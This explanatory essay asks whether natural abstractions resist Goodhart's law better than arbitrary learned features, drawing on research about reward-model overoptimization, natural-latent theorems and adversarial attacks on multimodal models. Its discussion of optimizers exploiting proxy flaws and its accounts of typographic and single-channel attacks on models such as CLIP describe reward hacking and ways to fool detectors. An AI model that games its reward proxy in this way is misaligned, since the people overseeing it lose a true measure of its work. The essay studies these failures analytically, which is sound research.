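# Would natural abstractions resist Goodhart's law better than arbitrary learned features?

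## What does it mean for a learned concept to resist Goodhart's law?

A neural network trained to classify photographs learns concepts that nobody programmed into it. For example, researchers can often find a direction in the network, meaning a weighted combination of the activities of its artificial neurons, whose value is high when a photograph shows trees and low when it does not. The network learns this direction during training because detecting trees helps it distinguish parks from car parks.

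One proposal for giving an AI system a goal is to point at a concept of this kind and have the system maximize its value. This is appealing for goals that are harder to define than trees. Nobody knows how to define "an honest answer" in code, but a network that predicts people well has presumably had to learn something close to it. The essay *Alignment By Default* argues that a model with enough predictive power contains the concept of human values somewhere, and that the main problem is to find where. It notes that nearly all of this argument also applies to trees.

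Even after we find the tree direction, optimizing for it can go wrong. A program can start from random pixels and change them a little at a time, always in whatever way most increases activation along the tree direction. Without added constraints, this search tends to end in high-frequency static that activates the tree direction strongly but contains no tree. *Feature Visualization*, an article on making images that maximize a chosen neuron, lists avoiding such patterns among the challenges of the technique.

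This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the example, the tree direction is the proxy that the search optimizes, and trees are the intended goal. Some researchers expect natural abstractions, the summaries of the world that many different learners arrive at, to fail less easily as optimization targets than features peculiar to one network.

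### Four mechanisms

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four ways optimization can break the link between a proxy and a goal. Garrabrant's examples, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcement *New paper* (2018), are about height and skill at basketball.

- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so whoever selects for the proxy also selects for noise. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not match the best player, whom Garrabrant put at 6'3".
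- *Extremal*: selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk.
- *Causal*: proxy and goal go together, but acting on the proxy does not move the goal. Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball.
- *Adversarial*: another agent, with aims of its own, games the proxy. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

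All four can occur with the tree direction. The top-scoring picture in a large collection of photographs probably owes part of its score to flattering light. The static is an extremal failure. A robot that has to raise the reading from its own camera could hang a poster of a forest in front of the lens. A landowner whose subsidy depends on the reading could put up plastic trees.

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the regressional variant is unavoidable because every inexact measure has it. But it can be mild. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings on average Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise)) points of the goal, or half a point when the variances are equal. The goal therefore keeps rising on average as the proxy score rises, but more slowly.

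In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, which learn from human preferences to score another model's outputs. They used one large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller proxies on its labels, and then optimized a language model against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, and they attributed the fall mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. This pattern is common but not universal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) saw the true reward rise and then fall in 19.3% of their experiments, which used small simulated environments with randomly drawn goals and proxies.

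### Generalization, not approximation

John Wentworth, a researcher who works on formalizing abstraction, argued in a comment under his essay *Why Agent Foundations?* that an imperfect proxy doesn't have to fail, however hard the search. He wrote that "Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation," and supported this with a short mathematical argument.

Let $u(x)$ be the true utility of an outcome $x$ and $\hat u(x)$ the proxy, and suppose the two never differ by more than $e$, for any $x$ whatever. Let $x^*$ be the outcome with the highest true utility and $\hat x$ the one with the highest proxy score. Then

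$$u(\hat x) \;\ge\; \hat u(\hat x) - e \;\ge\; \hat u(x^*) - e \;\ge\; u(x^*) - 2e.$$

The first and last steps use the assumption about the error, and the middle step holds because $\hat x$ maximizes the proxy. So even fully maximizing the proxy gives an outcome at most $2e$ worse than the best one. The gap reaches $2e$ when the proxy is $e$ too high for $\hat x$ and $e$ too low for the best outcome.

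The bound holds only if the approximation is within $e$ "for any $x$ whatever". A network's test results give only its average error on data like the training data, and a detector can be right on 99.9% of photographs but very wrong on static. Wentworth was answering a reader who had objected that no physical system meets an exact mathematical condition. The reader replied with a better objection, that a finite sample from a black box does not establish an approximation within $e$ either. This is correct for learned concepts, so the bound identifies where the danger lies but cannot be used to show that any particular network is free of it.

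Harm therefore requires both outcomes on which the proxy is badly wrong and a search that reaches them. The proxy is usually too high on those outcomes, though a proxy that badly underrates the best outcomes also does damage. Suppose a detector has a flaw that gives one image in ten thousand an undeserved top score. Someone who draws ten images at random and keeps the highest-scoring one picks one of those images about 0.1% of the time. With the same detector, this happens about 10% of the time with a thousand draws and is nearly certain with sixty thousand. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly warns that extremal failures may be invisible under weak optimization and then set in with little notice.

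*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a misspecified reward that depends only on outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and catastrophe results from the agent's competence. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained controller just falls over. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both averts catastrophe and produces valuable results from the same flawed objective.

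When no one can guarantee a maximum error, the next most useful thing to know is how often large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a normal distribution, the correlation between measure and goal weakens very slowly as selection gets stricter. If they follow a power law, which makes very large errors more common, the correlation can turn negative. The effect depends on how the error's distribution compares with the goal's. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization stays useful when the goal has the heavier tail, but becomes first useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, the result can be no better than not optimizing at all, even when training penalizes the system for drifting from its starting behaviour.

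Earlier results of this sort assumed that the error is independent of the goal, a strange assumption for a learned concept. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped this assumption and found that dependence does not change the nature of the effect as long as both tails are light. Natural abstractions will have errors, so the more useful question is then whether large errors are rarer in them, or harder for a search to find, than in arbitrary learned features.

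### How hard is the search?

To compare two concepts fairly, we have to optimize equally hard against both, so we need a measure of optimization pressure. The simplest is the $n$ in best-of-$n$ sampling, where one draws $n$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. When a search adjusts pixels or network weights gradually, the natural measure is the number of gradient steps. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for a real case similar to the tree direction. Prasad and colleagues trained small readout models, called probes, to detect from the internal activity of the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT whether it had properly corrected or retracted a doubtful claim. They then rewarded the model according to the probes. The rate of successful corrections and retractions went up over 360 training steps, and also in a separate test with up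 to 256 candidates. The proxy remained useful under this much optimization, although Prasad and colleagues grant that it might fail under more.

A more general measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting distribution. It is the average, over the optimized system's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become. For best-of-$n$, most researchers use the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives about 6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for a thousand candidates and about 10 for sixty thousand. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. If a model can give only two answers, each with probability one half, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.7 nats, however many samples one draws. The formula is close to the true divergence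 when no single output is likely to be drawn twice.

KL is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increased KL far more than best-of-$n$ did for a similar improvement. A system can change a lot in ways that affect neither score, while a small change in the right direction can have a large effect. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead.

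Within one optimization method, the curves are regular enough to define "resist". For best-of-$n$, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with $R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. The score initially climbs at a rate set by $\alpha$, peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and then declines. As the proxy models grew larger, $\beta$ shrank smoothly. One concept resists Goodhart's law better than another if, under the same kind of search, the true value peaks later and higher, or does not decline in the range tested.

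The detectors being compared must also be trained on the same amount of data, because a concept that looks sturdier only because its detector had more training examples is not thereby shown to be more natural. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the KL budget. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons closely fitted the predicted dependence on $M$. The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons increase it by about 2.3 nats.

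### Natural abstractions and model-specific features

In episode 15 of the AXRP podcast, Wentworth described natural abstractions as those on which many different kinds of minds would converge because of how the physical world is built. People care about trees and windows, he remarked, and not about fluctuations of quantum fields. His host, Daniel Filan, supplied a contrast from philosophy: the object made up of a random bit of Jupiter, a random bit of Mars and a random bit of Wentworth's hat. Nothing prevents a mind from having that concept, but no two minds would hit on it independently. (The formal version of a natural abstraction is the natural latent, a hidden quantity that each of several parts of the world reveals and that accounts for what those parts have in common.)

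Networks can have both sorts of concept. A feature is shared if it has a close counterpart in other, independently trained networks, and model-specific if it doesn't. The tree direction is probably shared. A direction that responds to trees, to the colour cast of one brand of camera and to a watermark in the lower left corner would probably be model-specific. Being shared is evidence that a feature is natural, but not proof, because two networks can pick up the same quirk from the same data.

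There are two main reasons to expect natural abstractions to resist Goodhart's law better than arbitrary learned features. The first is redundancy. A forest can be recognised by its leaves, bark, shade and birdsong, so a fake must reproduce all of these to fool a detector that checks them all. The second is convergence. If many networks learn the same concept, it is unlikely to contain a mistake peculiar to one of them.

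### Detection error and omission error

Both reasons concern how well the detector reads trees. Neither concerns whether trees were the right thing to ask for. To keep these apart, let $c(x)$ be the true amount of the concept in an outcome, $\hat c(x)$ what the learned representation reports, and $u(x)$ what the designer cares about, all on one scale. Then

$$\hat c(x) - u(x) \;=\; \underbrace{[\hat c(x) - c(x)]}_{\text{detection error}} \;+\; \underbrace{[c(x) - u(x)]}_{\text{omission error}}.$$

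If the first bracket never exceeds $d$ in size and the second never exceeds $o$, the earlier bound becomes $2(d + o)$. Redundancy and convergence could at most reduce $d$ to zero, which would leave a bound of $2o$. For example, an official who wants living woodland but maximizes the number of trees may get a plantation of identical saplings, all of them real trees and correctly counted. *Why Agent Foundations?* retells the story of a Soviet factory with a quota for the number of nails, which made huge quantities of tiny, useless ones and counted them accurately.

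Gao and colleagues note the same division as a limitation of their work on reward models. Their set-up captures the mismatch between a proxy and its labels but not the mismatch between the labels and what people intend, as when a labeller prefers an answer that only appears to do the job. Prasad and colleagues encountered omission in practice. Their probes were trained only to detect whether a doubtful claim had been properly dealt with, so the researchers multiplied the probe's score by separate scores for legibility and for staying on topic.

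## What makes an abstraction natural, and what do the theorems guarantee?

Two people can make the same predictions about the world while explaining it to themselves in quite different terms, so nothing obvious forces two minds to share a concept. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous. Yet children learn new words from a handful of examples, and separately trained networks often represent things in similar ways. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proposed the natural latent as what would guarantee such agreement.

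They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both divide what they observe into the same parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which could be two regions of a container of gas or two photographs of one tree. They also give every combination of observations the same probability:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid M^A] \;=\; P[X_1, X_2 \mid M^B],$$

where $M^A$ and $M^B$ are their models. But each model also contains a latent variable, a quantity that the agent does not observe and uses to explain what it does observe. Alice's latent $\Lambda^A$ and Bob's latent $\Lambda^B$ may have nothing obvious in common. When can Alice be sure that anyone who knows $\Lambda^B$ could work out $\Lambda^A$, whichever latent Bob happened to choose?

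### Mediation and redundancy

A natural latent has to meet two conditions. One is mediation, which means that the parts are independent of each other once the latent is known:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] \;=\; P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\; P[X_2 \mid \Lambda].$$

The latent accounts for whatever the parts have in common. For example, early rolls of a loaded die help predict later ones, but only because they reveal the die's bias. Someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing about the later rolls from the early ones.

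The other condition is redundancy, which means that each part reveals the latent by itself. In the exact case there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ with $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. In the approximate case,

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \;\le\; e \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The left side is a conditional entropy, the number of bits one would still need on average to specify $\Lambda$ after seeing $X_i$. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a picture of a bicycle cut into small patches. The bicycle's colour is redundant insofar as any one patch reveals it. (Mediation has an error in bits too, namely the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still give about each other once $\Lambda$ is known, written $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.)

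A variable can easily meet one condition without the other. A constant is perfectly redundant, because it takes no bits to specify, but it explains none of the dependence between $X_1$ and $X_2$. A complete copy of $X_1$ is a perfect mediator, but it usually can't be recovered from $X_2$. Even the bicycle's colour probably fails as a natural latent, because the patches also share the lighting, so someone who knows the colour can still use one patch to predict another's brightness.

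The temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container very nearly meets both conditions. If two chunks of the gas are some distance apart and each contain many molecules, either one alone gives a precise estimate of the temperature (redundancy). Chaotic motion wipes out any other traces one chunk might leave on the other, so their detailed states are nearly independent given the temperature (mediation).

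Many pairs of observations have no interesting natural latent. An exact one requires a quantity that can be calculated from either observation alone, and the observations must be independent given that quantity. The heights of two siblings are correlated, but no informative quantity can be calculated exactly from one height and also from the other.

How well a variable works as a natural latent also depends on the size of the parts. 500 rolls of a die reveal much more about its bias than one roll does, so the bias is a much better natural latent between two halves of a thousand rolls than between the individual rolls. The same applies to concepts such as "dog". A particular dog may have three legs, but two random groups of a thousand dogs will both show that dogs usually have four.

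### A mediator determines every redundant latent

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem connects the two conditions. If $\Lambda$ mediates between the parts and $\Lambda'$ is redundant over the same parts, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. The essay *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* compares the mediator to a pipe between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Information can only travel between the ends through the pipe, so whatever is present at both ends must have gone through it.

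A short proof by contradiction makes this exact. Let $\Lambda'$ be the answer to whether the gas is above 50 °C, and suppose that either chunk alone determines it with certainty. Suppose also that some mediator does not determine it, so that both answers are possible for some value of the mediator. The two chunks are independent given that value, so there is some chance that the first is above 50 °C while the second is below it. But the chunks always agree, so the mediator must determine the answer. The same argument works for any redundant latent with a countable set of values.

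With approximate conditions the proof takes two inequalities. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a proof of this kind, and for two parts it comes to

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \;\le\; H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda),$$

$$I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda) \;\le\; I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2).$$

The first line splits what $\Lambda$ leaves open about $\Lambda'$ into what even $X_1$ cannot resolve and what $X_1$ can. The second limits what $X_1$ can resolve. Since $X_2$ nearly gives away $\Lambda'$, anything that $X_1$ adds about $\Lambda'$ is mostly information about $X_2$, and the mediator has already accounted for nearly all of that. If the mediation error is $e_{\text{med}}$ and each redundancy error is at most $e_{\text{red}}$, putting the lines together gives

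$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \;\le\; e_{\text{med}} + 2\,e_{\text{red}}.$$

Small errors in the conditions therefore lead to small errors in the conclusion. The bound holds however the two latents are otherwise related, because each term on the right involves only one latent together with the observations. Assuming a joint distribution over latents from two different models, which *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* acknowledges might seem suspect, is therefore harmless for this bound.

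### Why only natural latents guarantee translation

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. By the theorem, every other mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. It also determines every other redundant latent, so it is the largest redundant one. Two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other. They carry the same information, though perhaps under different labels, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

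Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent is a mediator, since a model that leaves a correlation between its parts unexplained is unfinished. If Alice's latent is natural, then Bob's latent determines it. Bob might keep track of every molecule in the container and have no word for temperature, but his latent would still determine the temperature. Alice could not recover Bob's record of the molecules from her latent.

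The second theorem adds that natural latents are the only ones with this guarantee. Suppose Alice wants to be able to translate any mediator Bob might use into her latent. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as a mediator, because once $X_1$ is known, $X_2$ adds no information about it. He could likewise use $X_2$. So $X_1$ and $X_2$ must each determine Alice's latent on their own, which is the redundancy condition. A concept that isn't natural may still translate well between two agents with similar histories, but that agreement depends on those histories.

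None of this proves that learners will form natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give two intuitive reasons to expect that they will. A system that has to predict some observations from others through a narrow channel will tend to keep the smallest mediator. A system that has to reason well even when individual inputs are unreliable will tend to track what many inputs reveal.

### Two batches of coin flips

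Wentworth and Lorell work out one example in full. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which tells her whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Unless the coin is nearly fair, she will almost certainly get the same median both times.

The bias is an exact mediator here, because the flips are independent once the bias is known, so $e_{\text{med}} = 0$. The median of the first batch is the redundant latent. The first batch determines it exactly, but the second batch only allows a good guess. To find out how good, let $N_1$ and $N_2$ be the numbers of heads in the two batches and $n = 1000$. Every value of $N_2$ from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, and

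$$P[N_1 \mid N_2] \;=\; \binom{n}{N_1}\, \frac{B(N_1 + N_2 + 1,\; 2n - N_1 - N_2 + 1)}{B(N_2 + 1,\; n - N_2 + 1)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. For each $N_2$, adding up these probabilities over the values of $N_1$ on either side of 500 gives the chance of each median. The entropy of that two-way split, averaged over all values of $N_2$, is 0.058 bits.

A rough estimate confirms this. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03, so the median is in doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 6%. The uncertainty is then roughly one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

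The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within $0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12$ bits. One of the two redundancy errors is zero, so keeping them separate tightens the bound to 0.058 bits. If each batch had only one flip, the redundancy error would be 0.92 bits, and the second batch would give almost no information about the first. An abstraction can therefore be more or less natural, depending on how much evidence each part contains.

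The median is redundant but not a mediator, because someone who knows only that heads came up more often can still learn from one batch whether the coin is slightly or heavily loaded. The coin's bias mediates perfectly, but it can be redundant only after rounding, since no finite number of flips reveals every digit of a real number.

### From stochastic to deterministic latents

Earlier work on natural latents avoided the rounding problem with a weaker form of redundancy. A stochastic natural latent still has to mediate, but the parts don't have to reveal it. Once someone has seen one part, the other part must add almost nothing:

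$$I(\Lambda; X_2 \mid X_1) \le e \quad \text{and} \quad I(\Lambda; X_1 \mid X_2) \le e.$$

The stricter version, with $H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le e$, is called deterministic. The 2025 theorems use it throughout.

In August 2025, shortly before those theorems appeared, Wentworth and Lorell announced in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that whenever the weaker, stochastic kind exists, the stricter, deterministic kind does too. A reader illustrated the difference with a mirror that may fog up and skin that may get goose pimples, depending on the temperature. If both change at about the same temperature, they give the same information about it, but you can't work out the exact temperature from either, so the temperature is only a stochastic natural latent. The deterministic one is coarser and consists only of whether the temperature is above or below that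 threshold.

When the conditions hold exactly, a stochastic natural latent is easy to convert into a deterministic one. The observations fall into blocks, and either part of an observation reveals its block. Any stochastic natural latent consists of the block's label plus irrelevant noise, so discarding the noise is enough. The approximate case turned out to be much harder. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen reported that they worked through the proof for about 20 hours and found a fatal flaw in one step. Lorell helped them strengthen their counterexamples to show that the error in that step has no upper limit.

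The conclusion still held, however. Harwood and Gillen searched numerically for cases in which the best deterministic latent is much worse than the best stochastic one, and the largest ratio of total errors they found was about 1.82. In August 2026 Lorell used large language models to produce a new, computer-checked proof for the case of two parts. It shows that the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Other researchers have since reduced this factor to 96 and proved that it cannot be lower than 1.948.

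The result matters in practice because stochastic latents are easier to find in data. One looks for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. But a factor of 96 is loose. If the stochastic errors add up to 0.01 bits, the deterministic errors could add up to 0.96 bits, almost as much as the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

### What the theorems assume

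The agents must agree on the distribution of the observations $X_1$ and $X_2$, but they can disagree about everything else in the world. Two networks trained on photographs may come close to this for photographs, but they would not necessarily agree about other kinds of image.

They must also agree on how to divide the observations into parts, because a different division can create or destroy a natural latent. *Natural Abstractions* (Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, 2023) gives an example with two particles on a line that are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. If the parts are the two positions, each part reveals the shared sign. But a physicist could equally well describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and then the parts share no information.

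Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred way to divide a system into variables, because influences travel locally, so it makes little sense to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space. Jenner was not convinced, since physicists routinely describe large groups of particles by their centre of mass. Locality seems a reasonable guide for gases and photographs, but it is less clear what the local parts of "an honest answer" would be.

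Finally, the errors are averages over the agreed distribution, so rare cases barely affect them. If one part gives the wrong value of a yes-or-no latent in one case in ten thousand, this adds at most about 0.0015 bits to the redundancy error, roughly a fortieth of the error in the coin example. But a strong enough search can find and exploit a flaw this rare.

### Missing theorems and hidden encodings

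Jenner and colleagues identified the dependence on parts, among other gaps, two and a half years before the 2025 theorems. They also pointed out that no theorem showed that any broad class of learners would arrive at the same abstractions, or that natural abstractions form a discrete set. Any small patch of a rotating gear reveals the gear's speed $\omega$ and temperature $T$, but also $\omega^{\alpha} T^{\beta}$ for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The mathematics doesn't explain why people think in terms of speed and temperature rather than these other combinations.

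A third gap was in a claim Wentworth had called "basically proven", that a short summary captures everything about a system that matters far away. Jenner and colleagues objected that the theorems didn't address the summary's length. Wentworth basically agreed with all three points and wrote that he had been "a bit overexcited at the time". The 2025 theorems describe what follows if a latent is natural, but they don't fill these gaps or establish which latents a learner will form.

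The later theorems do answer another complaint, that the earlier ones concerned infinite limits. The bound $e_{\text{med}} + 2e_{\text{red}}$ applies directly to finite systems. One of the earlier theorems described the information that survives at an infinite distance, but useful abstractions work over finite distances. A gear's speed, for example, matters to someone a few feet away but not in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this criticism too, and added that finite systems had turned out to be harder than he expected.

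The objection about encoding still stands. Information theory measures how much one variable reveals about another, regardless of how hard that information is to extract. Jenner and colleagues illustrated this with a one-way permutation, a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled version contains all the information in the original but is useless to anyone who needs the original. The translation theorem guarantees that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, but not that anyone can compute that function. Wentworth "totally" agreed and said that encoding had been his main topic for the previous month.

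The theorem ensures only that the information is present in some form, but a designer who wants to point at a concept inside a network needs something as accessible as the tree direction. This is probably the most serious gap for that proposal. A reviewer of the critique added that a claim about what all minds learn should account for how much data and computation it takes to learn each abstraction.

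Jenner and colleagues also found it worrying that nobody had run major experiments on a largely empirical hypothesis in almost two years. Wentworth answered that he had run some simple checks on networks that recognize handwritten digits, and that he was trying to find the right theory quickly rather than to build a case that would be hard to attack. Looking back, Jenner stood by the critique and still considered Wentworth's writing on the subject far too optimistic.

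### Translation under optimization

Both theorems are about agents who describe a fixed world, and neither involves a search. A natural latent also has no built-in ranking of its values, so it gives a search no direction. Suppose Alice records the density of a wood as 1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high, while Bob uses 2 for low, 3 for medium and 1 for high. Each number determines the other, so the two latents are equally natural and translate perfectly. But maximizing Alice's number produces a dense wood, while maximizing Bob's produces one of medium density. A designer who wants to use a natural latent as a goal has to supply the ranking separately.

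Even with the right ordering, the theorems don't constrain what happens outside the agreed distribution. For example, two networks could have tree latents that satisfy mediation and redundancy exactly on photographs. A search for high activation tends to produce high-frequency static. If no photograph looks like this static, it has probability zero, so the networks' responses to it don't affect any of the entropies above. The theorems therefore hold whether both networks, only one, or neither detects a tree in it.

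Redundancy also ensures only that $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ agree in the cases the world normally produces. A search that can change $X_1$ without changing $X_2$ may produce cases in which the two readings disagree. Even a small change in the mix of cases can stop a latent from being natural at all. When the readings conflict, whether redundancy offers any protection depends on how the system combines them, and the theorems assume nothing about that.

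## Does redundant encoding stop an optimizer from exploiting a single channel?

The argument from redundancy is that each added channel makes a feature harder to fake. Suppose a landowner wants a subsidy for trees. If the inspector checks only for green leaves, the landowner could pass by stretching netting over some poles. Each further check, such as for bark or birdsong, makes faking more expensive, while real trees supply all the channels at no extra cost. With enough channels, planting trees should be the cheapest way to pass.

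Natural latents seem especially well suited to a defense based on redundant encoding, since every observed part is a channel that reveals them. But this redundancy protects a detector only if the detector reads those channels and combines them well.

### Nine thermometers

Suppose nine thermometers in a hall at 20 °C read 19.6, 19.7 and so on up to 20.4. A program earns a reward for raising the temperature that a detector computes from these readings.

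If the detector takes the mean, the program can hold a lighter under one thermometer until it reads 90 degrees higher, which raises the mean by 90/9 = 10 degrees. If the detector takes the median, the same lighter raises the median by at most 0.1 degrees. Four lighters can raise it only to 20.4, the highest unheated reading. With five lighters, the median is one of the heated readings, so the program can raise it without limit.

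Robust statistics measures an estimate's resistance to bad data by its breakdown point, the smallest fraction of readings that must be corrupted to move the estimate without limit. For nine readings, the breakdown point is 1/9 for the mean and 5/9 for the median. As the number of readings grows, the mean's breakdown point falls towards zero and the median's approaches one half. If adding a constant to every reading always adds the same constant to the estimate, the estimate can't have a higher breakdown point than the median, because a corrupted majority can't be distinguished from an uncorrupted one.

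A search for high scores only pushes readings up, though, so a detector could take the minimum instead. The program would then have to heat all nine thermometers. But a single thermometer that reads too low would now ruin the result. In general, if the detector reports the $r$-th lowest of $n$ readings, it takes $n - r + 1$ corrupted readings to push the result up without limit and $r$ to push it down. More protection against fakes therefore means less protection against channels that fail to detect the real thing, such as the leaves of an oak in winter.

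Whether heating the hall is cheaper than faking the increase depends on how the readings are combined. Suppose each lighter costs 10 and heating the hall by ten degrees costs 60. Faking that increase costs 10 if the score is the mean reading, 50 if it is the median and 90 if it is the minimum, so heating the hall is cheaper only with the minimum. The comparison also depends on the target. Heating the hall by 40 degrees costs far more than heating it by ten, but the same lighters can fake either increase. Stronger optimization can therefore make faking more attractive, even with the same number of channels.

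### Random faults and chosen ones

Redundancy works much better against accidents than against an opponent, who can make the median fail every time by holding lighters to five thermometers. If each thermometer instead has an independent 10% chance of reading far too high, the median fails only when at least five do so together, which happens in about 0.09% of halls, or one in 1,100.

A search can also exploit chance faults without tampering with any thermometer, just as it finds other rare flaws in a detector. Among a thousand such halls, there is about a 59% chance that at least one has five faulty thermometers. If one does, a search for the highest median will pick it.

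In the best direct test of the argument, *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to recognize actions in kitchen videos from the picture, the motion and the sound. They then altered one input at a time, choosing the small change that did the most damage. For the picture, no pixel could change by more than 8 levels out of 256.

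Yang and colleagues tested a network that averaged the predictions of three single-input networks. With clean inputs, it got the action right 27.6% of the time, a respectable score with 126 verbs and 331 nouns to choose from. When they altered any one of the inputs, accuracy fell to 0.0%. A network that learned its own way of combining the inputs fell from 30.2% to 0.0%. Networks that received only the two unaltered inputs scored 22% to 26%. Most of the necessary information was therefore still there, but the altered input outweighed it, just as one heated thermometer can outweigh eight accurate ones in a mean.

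### What a trained detector reads

Redundancy is a property of the world, and training may not reward a detector for using it. For example, a forest detector could ignore birdsong even though the forest has it.

A small example shows why. Suppose a concept has the value $c$, and two noiseless channels carry it at different strengths, $x_1 = a c$ and $x_2 = b c$. A detector outputs $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Any weights with $a w_1 + b w_2 = 1$ give a perfect score in training, including weights that ignore one channel completely. If training starts with both weights at zero and follows the gradient of the squared error, it ends at

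$$w_1 = \frac{a}{a^2 + b^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{b}{a^2 + b^2},$$

so the first channel supplies a share $a^2/(a^2+b^2)$ of the output. If its signal is three times as strong, its share is 90%, although the two channels are equally reliable.

If channels are noisy, the detector can gain some accuracy by reading more of them. When each channel equals $c$ plus independent noise, the most accurate weighted average weights each channel in inverse proportion to its noise variance. Nine equally noisy thermometers get a weight of 1/9 each, but if one has a third of the others' typical error, it gets 53% of the weight.

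This kind of noise also favours the mean, even though one lighter can defeat it. With normally distributed noise, the median of nine readings has about 1.5 times the variance of their mean, so training on ordinary data would favour averaging. A rule like the median does better in training only if the data include gross faults.

Shortcut learning is a network's reliance on an easy cue that works in training but not elsewhere. In ordinary photographs, a cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat. In a well-known case, Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2018 that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classify mainly by texture, while people classify by shape. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and reports a more recent example of models that overlook a channel they can read.

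One study used 300 images in which two different texts overlap, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten volunteers read both texts correctly in 96% of the images. Six models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, mostly read the outlined text as well as people did. None read the shaded text in more than 1% of the images, even when the instructions described both layers. When the researchers shrank the images until the outlines disappeared, the models read the shaded text 94% to 100% of the time. The two texts had different content, so the study did not test redundancy, but it shows that a model can fail to use a channel it is able to read when a sharper one is present.

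### Written labels

The best-known failure of this kind involves CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. Some of its units respond to a concept whether it appears as a picture or as a written word. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues showed that a written label on an object could activate these units and make CLIP classify the object as whatever the label said.

A unit that responds to both pictures of something and the written word for it is easier to fool than one that responds only to pictures. A label would not affect the picture-only unit. But if either the picture or the word is enough to activate a unit, it works like a detector that takes the maximum of its readings, so an optimizer needs to corrupt only one channel.

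More recent models still have the problem, though to very different degrees. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,162 objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. They asked models to choose between the object and the word, then repeated the test with the writing blanked out. A score below 50% means the model chose the word more often than the object.

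| Model | Correct with writing blanked out | Correct with writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (a large OpenAI version) | 99% | 34% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 99% | 52% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% |

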